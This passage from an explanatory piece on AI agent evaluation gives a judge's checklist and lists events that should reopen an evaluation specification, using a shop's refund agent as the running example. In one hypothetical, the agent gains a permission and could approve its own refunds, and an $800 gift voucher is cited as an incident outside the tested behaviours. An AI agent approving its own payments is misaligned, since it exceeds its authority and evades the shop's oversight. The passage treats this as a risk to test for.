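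None of the three papers tests whether its format improves reports. People who tried Evaluation Cards liked having the information in one place, and one said the time saved was "huge", but this is evidence about reading reports rather than writing them. The survey provides a baseline for measuring later changes. A stronger test would randomly assign evaluators to use a format or not, then ask readers which untested cases each report covers. Until somebody does this, an evaluator can choose whichever format suits her readers and attach the claim sentence and specification to it.

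### A judge's checklist

Anyone deciding whether to accept an evaluation can start with the questions below. The developer is the company that supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use.

| Question | Who holds the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| What observation would show that the claim is false? | Whoever makes the claim |
| Did the evaluator write down the space before she saw the results? | Whoever ran the test, usually the developer |
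| Is the tested system the one people will use? | Developer for the model and its settings; deployer for added instructions and tools |
| Do the declared situations and weights match real use? | Deployer, from its logs |
| Could the test have recorded the harm in question, and did anyone check? | Whoever ran the test |
| Does the evidence fit the form of the claim (existence, rate or absence)? | Whoever ran the test |
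| Does each exclusion have a reason that still holds? | Developer for limits on the model; deployer for its own controls |
| If the argument combines studies, do their objects, populations, conditions, outcomes and periods match? | Both |
| Could one study's result depend on something that the other averaged over? | Both |
| Can anyone observe the outcome that the claim is about? | Usually the deployer |
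| When does the claim expire, and who will notice? | Both |

A "no" doesn't always mean rejecting the system. If the weights don't match real use, the judge can ask for reweighted results, as the laptop shop should. If the test couldn't have recorded the harm, she needs a new test or a narrower claim, because reanalysis won't help. If nobody can observe the outcome, Reynolds considers the argument itself defective. For example, a law firm that never learns whether errors reach its clients has no basis for a claim about harm to them.

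The deployer often has the best evidence about real use, but also an interest in a good result. Lin and colleagues discuss this tension in automated driving, where Waymo's own mileage records allowed a comparison that public crash reports can't support. They would keep operators involved in evaluations, but recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can get the data.

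### Events that reopen a specification

A claim can expire before its end date. Five kinds of event should make the evaluator return to the specification:

| Event | What to reconsider | Evidence from the developer | Evidence from the deployer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | All results that depend on the model's behaviour | What changed, and its own test results | New runs on the deployer's own cases |
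| New tool | Environment, behaviour set, and exclusions that assumed the tool was absent | Known failures with similar tools | The tool's possible states and side effects |
| New permission | Which actions are possible, and how much harm they could do | Safeguards built into the product | Access settings and payment or file records |
| New user group | Inputs, weights and assumptions about attackers | Problems reported by similar customers | Who the users are and what they ask for |
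| Incident outside the behaviour list | Behaviour set, scoring rules and earlier logs | Similar incidents elsewhere | Full record of the incident and its consequences |

The refund specification lapses if the model, instructions, tools or refund limit changes, so it covers the first two events but misses the other three. Suppose the shop gives the agent permission to record approvals. None of the listed items has changed, but the agent could now approve its own refunds, and even a payment tool that enforces the limit would process them. New wholesale customers might place larger orders and send different messages. The evaluator should add all three missing events to the specification.

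The $800 gift voucher is an incident outside the original list of behaviours. After finding such an incident, the evaluator should search the old logs for others and decide with the shop whether vouchers need a separate claim.

Reynolds points out that after an update, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. For a new model version, the refund evaluator could keep her factors and weights, but she would need new conversations for both claims. She could first run the new version alongside the old one on real messages, with its payments switched off, and compare what each would have done.

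This depends on the developer telling the shop that the model has changed. A contract can require notice, and some providers let customers stay on a fixed version. The shop can also run the same few hundred test conversations every night and investigate sudden differences, though this could miss a small change. If the provider won't fix the version or explain its updates, the shop can't know whether the 3,000 conversations still describe the agent it is using. It would have to limit the agent to refunds it can afford to get wrong, or have the agent recommend refunds for staff to pay.
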